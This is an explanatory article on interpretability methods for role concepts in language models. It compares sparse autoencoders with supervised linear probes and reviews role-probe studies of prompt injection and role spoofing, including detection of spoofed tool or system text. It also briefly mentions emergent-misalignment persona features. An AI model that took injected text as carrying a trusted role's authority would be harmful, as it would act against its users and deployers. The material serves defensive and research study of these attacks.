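# Finding Role Concepts in Language Models: Unsupervised Feature Discovery Compared with Supervised Probing

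## Role concepts, probes and learned features

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and a chatbot is such a model continuing a conversation. The right continuation depends on who wrote the preceding words, who the next words are for, and what sort of speaker should produce them. Models represent some of this information in the long lists of numbers they compute while processing text. A role concept is anything a model represents in this way about who is speaking, who they are speaking to, or what part a speaker plays.

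Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, look for role concepts in two ways. In supervised probing, they collect text labelled by role and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's internal numbers. In unsupervised feature discovery, they train a second network, without role labels, to break those numbers down into recurring components, then search for components that respond to roles. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two methods by whether concepts are inputs or outputs. Researchers supply a known concept at the start when they want to detect or change it, and get concepts at the end when they are looking for unknown ones.

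### Four kinds of role concept

Message roles are the easiest role concepts to define. Chat software wraps each stretch of text in tags that give its source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes five sources: system text (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), user text, the model's reasoning before it answers, the assistant's answer, and tool output such as a web page. It defines the role of each piece of text by its tags, so every piece has one correct label. The model's representation can still differ from the tag. When Ye and colleagues put user tags around all the text in a short conversation about gardening, their classifier still gave the passages in the style of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning.

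A persona is any character the model speaks as, including its default Assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google chat model, to be a janitor at a CD store, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy, and compared these personas with the default Assistant. All five characters answer under the same assistant tag, so message role does not distinguish them.

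Models may also represent social roles or attributes that they infer about the user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its internal representation of the user to low socioeconomic status, it replied that no direct flights were available.

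Finally, some role concepts are conversational positions, such as being the person addressed. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) study "addressivity", the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's term for the orientation of an utterance toward an addressee. A model's output has an addressee when the model is instructed to respond to what the user says, but not when it is instructed to continue a text. To separate the addressee's position from the addressee's identity, they trained models on conversations in which the other party's tag read "John" instead of "user". The models were about as sycophantic (inclined to agree and flatter) toward five other names as toward John, which suggests that the presence of an addressee mattered more than the addressee's identity. However, every name appeared in the same slot of the chat format, so the experiment is less able to separate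 the effect of having an addressee from the effect of the format.

These role concepts occur together in ordinary conversation. A user's message carries the user tag, reads like a question, comes from a person of a particular age and addresses the assistant. A method that seems to have found one concept may instead have found another, or only the wording associated with the first. Researchers therefore build contrast sets, which are paired inputs meant to differ only in the role concept under study. For example, Ye and colleagues place the same passage of web text inside each of the five kinds of tag.

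### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, this vector has 5,120 entries. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector that connects the layers the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Each part of each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs.

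Information in these models flows only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of two sentences that begin "The bar", one about closing time and the other about metal. At the token "bar", the model cannot yet determine which meaning applies, because the deciding words come later. Similarly, a clue about a role at the end of a message cannot affect the activations at its beginning, so a researcher has to choose which tokens to examine.

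The individual entries of the residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for concepts as directions, each given by a vector d that can combine all the entries. The projection of an activation x onto d is how far x extends along d. The dot product x·d, the sum of the products of matching entries, equals this projection multiplied by d's length, so the two are equal when d has length one.

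The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), a study of how models choose between "a" and "an", gives two cautions about it. Information about a concept may occupy several dimensions instead of one, and an outside classifier's ability to read that information does not establish that the model uses it. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a geometric problem. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, but some directions must then overlap, so a measurement along one also picks up part of its neighbours.

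### Reading a concept with labels

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label that people supplied. For a yes-or-no question it computes a score and turns the score into a probability:

s = w·x + b

p = sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts the weight vector w and the offset b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Chen and colleagues used probes of this form, one for each category of each attribute. For several roles at once, the probe has a weight vector and an offset for each role k, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

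p(k) = e^(s_k) / Σ_j e^(s_j), where s_k = w_k·x + b_k

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) applies this version to system, user, assistant and tool text.

The difference-of-means direction is simpler still. It is the average activation on one labelled set minus the average on another:

d = mean(x over the positive set) − mean(x over the negative set)

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a difference of means to measure how far a model has moved from its default character. They had three open models answer the same questions, both as the default Assistant and as each of 275 characters. They averaged the activations over the response tokens, then subtracted the mean of the character vectors from the mean for the default Assistant. The resulting vector points from the average role-played character toward the Assistant.

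Suppose each activation has two numbers, and user tokens average (3, 1) while tool tokens average (1, 1). The difference of means, d, is then (2, 0). A probe with w = (2, 0) and b = −4 scores the two averages at 2 and −2, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 that the text came from a user. Here w and d are the same, but in real data they usually differ, because training tilts w away from directions in which activations vary a lot within each group, while d includes every average difference between the groups, intended or not. Shi and colleagues note that differences of means can miss a property that changes the spread of the activations but not their average.

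Chen and colleagues' probes read the four user attributes with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that used only the wording of the conversations, without a language model, did about as well on all four. The probes' accuracy therefore does not show whether Llama-2-Chat-13B has a model of its user. The changed answer about flights bears more directly on that question because it came from altering the model's activations.

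### Learning features without labels

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns to take an activation apart and put it together again. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer vector z, and its decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets small or negative values to zero (it is not the sigmoid of the probe). Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching row of W_dec is that feature's direction. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises an objective with two terms:

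L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on z)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The penalty, either the sum of the absolute values in z or the number of nonzero entries, rewards using few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Peng and colleagues explain that sparsity makes sense because a corpus may span a vast number of concepts, but a single sentence usually contains only a few. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a dictionary of 2.1 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 64 active on any one token. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input.

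For feature j, the encoder computes σ(x·w_j + b_j), where w_j is the j-th column of W_enc. Apart from σ, this is the formula of a linear probe, so Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. A probe's weights are learned from labels, whereas a feature's weights are learned by reconstructing activations using few active features. This objective does not require a feature to match a concept that people have a word for. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also stress that each feature reads from the residual stream through its encoder column and writes to it through its decoder row.

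### Steering and ablation

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations and observing how the output changes:

x ← x + αd

The direction can come from a probe, a difference of means or a decoder row, and α sets the strength. In the two-number example, adding d = (2, 0) to the average tool token gives (3, 1), the average user token. This necessarily changes the probe's reading, but only the model's output can be used to check whether it now treats the text as a user's. Danilov and colleagues scale each SAE direction by the feature's highest activation in their data and use coefficients of 2 and −2, which are strong enough to make the effects easy to judge.

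Jørgensen and Hansen instead set a feature's activation to a fixed value α and add back the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The algebra reduces to x ← x + (α − z_j)W_dec[j]. With α = 0 this becomes the ablation of a feature, which Liu and Deng use to test what depends on it:

x ← x − z_j W_dec[j]

To ablate a direction that did not come from an SAE, one scales it to length one, writes it as u, and removes the projection:

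x ← x − (x·u)u

Both averages in the two-number example then become (0, 1), so no probe can separate them. Sun and colleagues made the equivalent change to the model's weights, so that no part of the network could write along their addressivity directions. In most cases the models became worse at identifying whom the next speaker in a group conversation was addressing, which is evidence that the directions contribute to that task.

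The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Chen and colleagues trained one set of probes on activations taken after an added prompt about the user's attribute, and a second set on activations at the end of the user's last message. The first set read all four attributes slightly better, but steering with the second set changed the answers as intended more often. On the gender questions, for example, the second set succeeded 93% of the time and the first set 80%.

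### Where human judgement enters

Researchers make the decisive judgements about a probe before they train it. Chen and colleagues chose their four attributes because they considered them culturally central and relevant to decisions such as hiring and lending. They divided age into four bands. They initially included a non-binary gender category but removed it after finding, among other problems, that the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers conflated gender identity with sexual orientation. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) uses a different list of attributes, which includes marital status and proficiency in English. Researchers can hand part of this work to other models, but the list is still drawn up before any activations are collected. Lu and colleagues, for example, developed their 275 characters with Claude Sonnet 4 and had GPT-4.1 mini judge whether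 each response fitted its character.

An SAE needs no such list, but someone has to choose its training text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* trained its SAE on documents of the kind used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, and then applied it to chat conversations. An SAE has limited capacity, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that broad training data pushes it toward common patterns and leaves little room for specialised ones, which could include a role that seldom appears outside chats.

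Researchers then select among the learned features, and this step is not unsupervised even though the training was. Danilov and colleagues examined five tokens at the boundary between turns, together with the words "you" and "I". They kept only features active in at least 40% of samples at the boundary tokens, or at least 60% at the pronouns, and discarded features that were about equally common across the Assistant, the four personas and stories. These and further filters reduced 31,357 features at the middle of their three layers to 225. Sun and colleagues use labels directly. They average each feature's activation over the two halves of a contrast set and pick the feature with the largest difference, which is the difference-of-means calculation applied to feature activations.

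Naming a feature is the last step, and it is easy to get wrong. Peng and colleagues describe the usual automated procedure, in which a language model compares texts that activate a feature strongly with texts that do not and proposes a description. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature that responded strongly to passages of step-by-step reasoning because it detected a style of writing, namely first-person sentences with words such as "first", "next" and "effectively". It responded just as readily to a passage about someone cleaning a microphone, so naming it "the model's own reasoning" from the reasoning passages alone would have been a mistake.

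Both methods can miss roles. A probe can't detect a role outside its list, and an SAE may never have learned a feature for a role that the model does represent; Jørgensen and Hansen warn that a complete set of features is not guaranteed. Both methods also build in assumptions. A softmax probe divides its probability among the listed roles even when none of them fits, and according to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), every SAE design includes assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts, which affect what the SAE can detect.

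One method can be used to check the other. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes two research groups that studied models that had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow task. One group compared features before and after that training and found that a "toxic persona" feature had changed most. The other compared activations when a prompt encouraged a trait with activations when a prompt suppressed it. Both groups found persona directions and could increase or reduce the harmful behaviour by steering. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the two methods use different data, because a flaw in a shared contrast set would distort both results.

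## Training a probe on labelled role data

A role probe is a linear probe whose labels are roles. To build one, a researcher lists the roles, collects text whose role is known, chooses which layers and tokens to take activations from, fits the classifier, and tests it on another kind of text. Ye and colleagues built probes for message roles this way to study prompt injection, a security problem in which a model gives text from an untrusted source the authority of a trusted one. They designed their training data so that only the tags differed between roles, but the probes still responded strongly to writing style.

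### Choosing the classes

Ye and colleagues used the five message roles as their classes and took the labels from the tags, so nobody had to judge what a passage sounds like. The researcher still has to decide what counts as a tag, because chat formats differ between models and many use several tokens to open a role, including special markers, role names and line breaks. Ye and colleagues defined a tag as the complete sequence of tokens that a model's format requires to open or close a role.

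The probe gives each token a probability for every role on the list. The researchers call the probability of reasoning "CoTness", after "chain of thought", a common name for a model's reasoning:

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h_t)

Here h_t is the activation at token t. Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the other roles. Each score, such as a Userness of 80%, depends partly on which other roles are among the probe's classes. A probe with no information would average 20% per role with five classes and 33% with three. Ye and colleagues give a chance level of about 33% for one of their tests, which suggests that they used three roles for that test.

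### Putting the same text in different tags

A probe trained on ordinary conversations may learn to detect a message's tag, its style, or a mixture of the two, because tag and style almost always go together in such data. User messages have user tags and usually look like questions or requests, while reasoning has reasoning tags and reads like analysis. Suppose that one entry of an activation is 1 when the tags mark a token as user text, that another is 1 when the token sounds like a user, and that both are 0 for tool text. A probe with weights (1, 0) would use only the tag, one with weights (0, 1) only the style, and one with weights (0.5, 0.5) both equally. These probes would give a token different scores only if its tag and style disagreed, so collecting more ordinary conversations would not show which one training had produced.

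Ye and colleagues broke this link by using text that has no role of its own. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma 3, two large collections of pretraining text, and put every passage inside each of the five kinds of tag, which gave 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens. In their illustration, "Beginners BBQ Class!" appears once as system text, once as user text, and so on. Because the five copies of each passage are identical, a classifier that had only the words could do no better than chance.

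The token "BBQ" also has the same embedding in every copy, whichever tag comes before it. Any difference between its activations must therefore come from the surrounding tokens, whose information reaches it through attention.

The classes can differ in the position of the passage as well as in their tags, because many chat formats place the model's reasoning inside the assistant's turn. For the reasoning class, the researchers put the passage between the thinking tags. For the assistant class, they had to put it after a completed block of reasoning. If that block always had the same length, the probe could learn to identify assistant text by its distance from the thinking tags, so they filled the block with random text of varying length and discarded the activations from this filler. The filler pushed the assistant passages further along the sequence, so they placed matching filler before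 the tags in the other classes.

### Choosing layers and tokens, and fitting the probe

Ye and colleagues took activations from every token of a passage but not from the tags. At a tag, the probe could identify the role from the token's own embedding, so its accuracy there would not show how the tag affects the text that follows. They trained a separate probe for each layer they examined and mainly report results from the middle layer, because earlier research found that middle layers tend to represent meaning most clearly.

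The classifier is the softmax probe described earlier. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, rebuilt the method for two newer models and give the quantity that training minimises:

½‖W‖² + C · Σ_i CE_i, where CE_i = −log p_i

W contains the weights for all the roles, and p_i is the probability the probe assigns to the correct role of token i. A token's loss is about 0.1 if this probability is 90%, and about 2.3 if it is 10%. The term ‖W‖² penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training passages, and C sets how much the token losses count relative to this penalty.

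The researcher then needs new passages to check the fit. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, which also reuses the method, splits its data by document, with 630 documents for fitting and 70 for validation. This keeps all the tagged versions of a passage in the same set. If tokens were split at random, the probe could be trained on one version of a passage and validated on nearly the same activations from another.

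None of these settings has a standard value. Edelman and colleagues tried 136 combinations for Qwen3.5-27B and 128 for Gemma 4 31B, two open models from Alibaba and Google. They varied the list of roles, the layer, the point within the layer, the strength of the penalty and the scaling of the activations. They also dropped the first 32 tokens of each passage. Their best probe for Qwen used layer 60, three roles and C = 1,000, while their best for Gemma used all the layers together, all the roles and C = 0.01. They ranked the probes by how well they detected text posing as another role, so these settings may not be the best for classifying ordinary text. The differences still suggest that settings chosen for one model may not suit another.

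### Testing the probe on real conversations

Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it was accurate on neutral passages that it had not trained on and also identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. They reasoned that a probe that succeeded on the artificial data but failed on conversations was probably relying on some peculiarity of the artificial data. However, tag and style agree in correctly tagged conversations, so a probe could pass the second check by detecting either one. Discarding the probes that fail it might even favour those that are sensitive to style.

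To separate the two cues, the researchers changed a conversation's tags but not its words. They started with a two-turn exchange in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, how to grow tomatoes. They measured role probabilities for the exchange with its correct tags, with no tags, and with one pair of user tags around the whole text. The table gives the average probability of each stretch of text's original role.

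| Text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user's messages | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The assistant's answers | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With correct tags, the probe also kept the roles apart, giving user tokens an average CoTness of only 3% and assistant tokens 5%. Removing the tags changed very little. When user tags surrounded everything, the reasoning had an average Userness of 2% and the assistant's answers 1%, even though all of it was now user text by the researchers' definition.

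The paper's first author, commenting on a forum as charlescye, explains that the researchers ran the whole conversation through the model at once, so each token still had the preceding turns as context. Removing the tags didn't change the wording or order of the turns, and an answer may be recognisable partly because it follows a question. The experiment shows that something other than the tags produces the scores, but it doesn't separate the effect of style from the effects of the messages' meaning and order.

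Because a single conversation about gardening is also a small sample, Ye and colleagues took user messages from 200 real conversations in two public datasets. They had each of four open models write the replies, so that the assistant text was in the tested model's own style. They then compared the correctly tagged conversations with versions in which tool tags surrounded everything. If the probes followed the tags, the Userness of the user messages would fall to about 0% and their Toolness would rise to about 100%.

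| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

User-style text kept a Userness of 76% to 88% inside tool tags. Assistant-style text was even less affected, keeping an Assistantness of 85% to 98%. The pattern was similar across the models' layers, so it does not depend on choosing the middle layer.

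The tags still had some effect, which percentages can understate. The softmax function compresses large scores, so near 100% a large change in an activation produces only a small change in probability. For gpt-oss-20b, the average probability fell from 99.7% to 87.6%. In a two-class probe, the same fall for a single token would mean that the underlying score dropped from about 5.8 to 2.0. The probe would still classify the token as "user", but the tag would have moved the activation a long way. These results are therefore better evidence about which cue has more influence on the probe's output than about how much information about the tag remains in the activation.

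The results for reasoning also come from a favourable case. Ye and colleagues report that a linear probe could easily separate user and assistant text in every model they tested, but that reasoning was less often easy to separate. They describe all roles as especially easy to separate in gpt-oss-20b. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the tests did not cover the largest models.

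### Why a probe trained on tags responds to style

The probe's scores on untagged text closely matched the original roles. This is surprising because style could not have helped the probe during training, when every passage appeared in the same style under every tag. If a model represented tags and styles in unrelated directions, removing the tags should have left the probe with almost no signal. Its scores would not necessarily be exactly at chance, since a softmax probe must distribute its probability somehow, but we would not expect them to match the original roles.

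Ye and colleagues conclude that the model does not distinguish text tagged as reasoning from text that sounds like reasoning. On their reading, both cues feed one internal signal that means roughly "this is my reasoning", and style has the stronger influence when they conflict. Edelman and colleagues point out that a model can determine roles almost perfectly on ordinary training data by several methods, including using the content of a message, because all the cues agree there. Only unusual text reveals which method it has learned. The model may therefore have picked up the same confound that Ye and colleagues removed from their probe's training data.

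In a footnote, Ye and colleagues qualify the claim that tag and style activate the same feature: they are the "same up to overlapping linear projections". An example with two numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that reasoning tags shift an activation by (2, 1) and that a reasoning style shifts it by (0, 5). These are clearly different directions. A probe with weights (2, 1) nevertheless responds equally to both:

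tag: 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

style: 2·0 + 1·5 = 5

A probe with weights (1, 0) would score the tag 2 and the style 0. In this example the model represents the two cues separately, and later layers could still recover the true tag, but someone with only the (2, 1) probe would see a single signal. The experiments are strong evidence against unrelated directions, but they fit either one shared signal or two that overlap.

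The training data may have made such overlap harder to detect. Web pages probably contain little text that sounds like a model's private reasoning, so the activations may not have varied much along the direction for that style, and training would have done little to tilt the probe's weights away from it. One could check this by writing passages in the style of each role, putting every passage inside every kind of tag, and training a new probe to predict the tag. If that probe succeeded whatever the style, the model would be representing the tag separately from the style.

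It is also uncertain whether the model uses the probe's direction. charlescye describes the directions as downstream measurements of the role feature, not as the vector that causes the behaviour. Early steering experiments gave good results that later proved not to be robust. A role probe might therefore give a useful measurement of the role even though steering along its direction would not change the model's behaviour.

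To test which features of style matter, Ye and colleagues took passages that imitated gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, with an average CoTness of 79%, and had another model rewrite one feature at a time while keeping the argument the same. Replacing "we" and "us" reduced the average to 75%, replacing the phrase "The user" reduced it to 65%, and turning clipped fragments into ordinary sentences reduced it to 42%. Because the meaning stayed the same, these results are better evidence for an effect of style than the gardening conversation.

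Some of the cues are surprisingly narrow. In gpt-oss-20b's chat format, reasoning begins directly after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" with a space. The token without the space strongly increased CoTness on its own, and the token with the space did not. Part of the apparent sensitivity to writing style is therefore sensitivity to a missing space caused by the chat format.

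For the system role, position mattered more than style. The researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at the 100th token. Systemness was close to 100% for the earliest untagged tokens and about 5% for the real system prompt. The filler in the training data had kept positions equal across the roles, so the probe could not have learned to associate early positions with the system role from its labels. System prompts normally come first, and the researchers infer that gpt-oss-20b has learned to treat an early position as a sign of system text. They did not test whether this holds for other models.

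Results are more mixed when models are asked directly about roles. Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation and asked whether the message containing a particular snippet was a tool result. In one test, the content of the message suggested the wrong role. In the other, the content was random web text that gave no clue to the role, but the formatting around it was misleading. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when the content was misleading but often wrong when the formatting was. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was wrong more often with misleading content than with misleading formatting. The results depended on the wording of the question, and the researchers do not claim that any model always relies on the same mixture of cues. They do suggest that style is one of several cues and that its importance differs between models.

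### Reusing the method on Qwen and Gemma

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* applied role probes to layer 20 of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and layer 16 of Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. As in the original design, the text stayed the same while the role changed. The study then used the probes to compare prompt-injection attacks with harmless inputs. It reports results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

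The study measures how well the probe's score separates attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs, with separate figures for successful and unsuccessful attacks. For Qwen, the figures are 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for unsuccessful ones. This means that a randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless input about 82% of the time, and an unsuccessful attack did so about 63% of the time. The corresponding figures for Gemma are 0.802 and 0.757. Combining all the attacks gives 0.707 for Qwen and 0.770 for Gemma. The study does not report how well the score separates successful attacks from unsuccessful ones, and these figures are not enough to calculate it.

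These numbers are consistent with a link between what the probe measures and how the model behaves, but they do not replicate the original finding about user-style text in tool tags. The score averages Systemness, rather than Userness, over up to 16 tokens of the untrusted text. Both the attacks and the harmless inputs appeared inside a user message, so the experiment did not test user-style text inside tool tags. The study describes the adaptation as exploratory.

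Other factors could also explain the difference between successful and unsuccessful attacks. The study replaced some failed attacks with rewritten versions that had succeeded, and these make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma. It warns that its scores may reflect wording, length, source or type of attack. Length is a particular concern because Systemness fell steeply with position in gpt-oss-20b. If it also falls with position in Qwen and Gemma, a longer passage could have a lower average for reasons unrelated to its perceived authority.

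Edelman and colleagues noted that the original probes learned from single messages. They instead trained their probe on generated conversations with successive system, user, assistant and tool turns. They filled every turn with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so the content had neither style nor meaning. Their probe had only two classes, tool text and text from the user or assistant, and took all the layers together as input.

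Training on conversations with several roles may help because the probe then has to identify which turn the current token belongs to. When a sequence contains only one message, the probe can succeed by detecting a tool tag anywhere earlier in the text.

The new probes detected over 99% of the messages that contained text imitating another role and had misled the model at least once in eight attempts. They flagged no harmless messages. The best probe built the original way did noticeably worse. The new probes' readings also matched the models' answers about who had written a passage, unless the passage included instructions on how to answer such questions. In those cases the models' answers became unreliable, but the probes still worked.

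This comparison doesn't establish which change caused the improvement. The new probes were trained on tokens from 86,650 conversations, and the rebuilt ones on tokens from only 250 passages. The list of roles and the layers often differed too. Edelman and colleagues did find that random tokens made better training data than the other text they tried, which suggests that a role probe can learn to follow turns in a conversation without training on meaningful sentences.

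## Checking whether a probe reads the model or only the text

Ye and colleagues could put the same passage inside five different tags, so its words revealed nothing about the label. Nobody can do this with a user's age or education, because the model's only evidence about them is the conversation. A probe that identifies users' age groups with 98% accuracy may be reading the model's estimate of their age, or it may be detecting telltale words that the activations encode along with the rest of the text. A flexible probe with enough training data may also have learned to predict the labels itself. Even if the model does represent the user's age, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses this information in its answers.

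### What a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes took activations from ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word in a sentence to one of 45 grammatical categories, such as noun or verb. For comparison, the researchers built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising each word and memorising its category. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

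selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labels. With only 10 hidden units, its accuracy on the real task barely changed (97.2%), but its accuracy on the control task fell to 80.6%.

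Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because a probe can identify individual words more easily there.

Later work questioned the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one category in a control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the study's other tests ranked it the most selective. A representation that identifies words clearly makes the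 control task easier, so a high control score is not always due to the probe itself.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. Role probes could use the same control, since roles also tend to occur at particular positions in a conversation.

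Control tasks do not, however, show whether a probe relies on telltale words. A classifier that predicts a user's age by counting the words in a conversation may do very well with the real labels. If each conversation gets a random label instead, the classifier's accuracy on new conversations will fall to about chance, because nothing it memorises carries over to them. Its selectivity is therefore high, even though it uses no language model.

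*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That inference is too strong for a role concept such as the user's age, because activations can encode age merely by preserving words associated with it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a probe identifies grammatical categories with 85% accuracy but may only be detecting which word is present.

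### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A more direct check is to train a classifier on the text and compare its performance with the probe's. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried several classifiers based on word statistics and kept the best one, which did significantly worse than the activation probe on the evaluation datasets. This is good evidence that the probe was not just using word counts.

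Pranjal Garg, in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a scale. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs can support, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input can support. For a numerical target T, simple inputs O and full input I, Garg defines them as shares of explained variance:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

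The distance between them is the headroom. A probe's normalised score, U, is the fraction of the headroom that it recovers:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For categories such as age groups, Garg uses accuracy in place of explained variance. Suppose a probe scores 0.95, a word classifier sets the floor at 0.93 and the ceiling is 1.00. Then U = 0.02 / 0.07 ≈ 0.29. With a floor of 0.50, the same probe would have a U of 0.90. When the floor is close to the ceiling, a small error in the floor also changes U substantially. If the true floor in the first example were 0.95, U would be zero, and if it were 0.91, U would be 0.44.

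The floor depends on what counts as a simple input. A model computes its activations from the text, so the activations cannot contain more information about the user than the text does. Replacing the word classifier with another large language model might therefore raise the floor to the ceiling. Garg's classifier takes counts of short sequences of words and characters as input and can learn only from the probe's training examples. The headroom is then what the language model adds through its earlier training or its computation.

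The ceiling is unknown for most text. Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. A weak word classifier underestimates the floor, which raises U and makes the probe look better.

Changing the test data can give a probe more room to outperform a word classifier. Garg examined published probes that predict whether a statement is true. On statements comparing the sizes of numbers, a word classifier was 97% to 99% accurate, so a probe could do little better. When Garg trained the word classifier on those statements and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, about chance. The published probes reached 97% on the same transfer, for a U of 0.94.

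When a classifier is transferred to a new dataset, a cue it learned can also indicate the opposite label. A word classifier that learned from "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong. That score is too far below chance to be a sensible reference point, so Garg compares the raw scores in such cases.

### The wording behind the user-attribute probes

Chen and colleagues needed conversations in which the user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status was known. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with an assigned attribute, which produced 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute. Their reading probes used activations from the end of an added sentence such as "I think the age of this user is". Their control probes, meant for steering, used activations from the end of the user's last message and were slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%. (Despite the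 name, control probes have nothing to do with control tasks.)

Chen and colleagues argued that the probes were not just reading raw text, because their accuracy rose with depth in the model. A simpler explanation is that accuracy would rise with depth even if attention collected only telltale words. The added sentence ends in the same word in every conversation, so that token's embedding has no information about the user. All such information has to reach the token through attention, layer by layer.

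Garg trained word classifiers on the same released conversations, holding out 20% for testing. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy with that of the reading probes. U is calculated using the floor from the whole conversation.

| Attribute | Chance | Floor, whole conversation | Floor, user's words only | Reading probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
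| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

Each reading probe's accuracy lies within the 95% confidence interval of the floor. Predictions from the user's words alone are as accurate as predictions from the whole conversation, so the cues are in what the role-played users write and not in the chatbot's replies.

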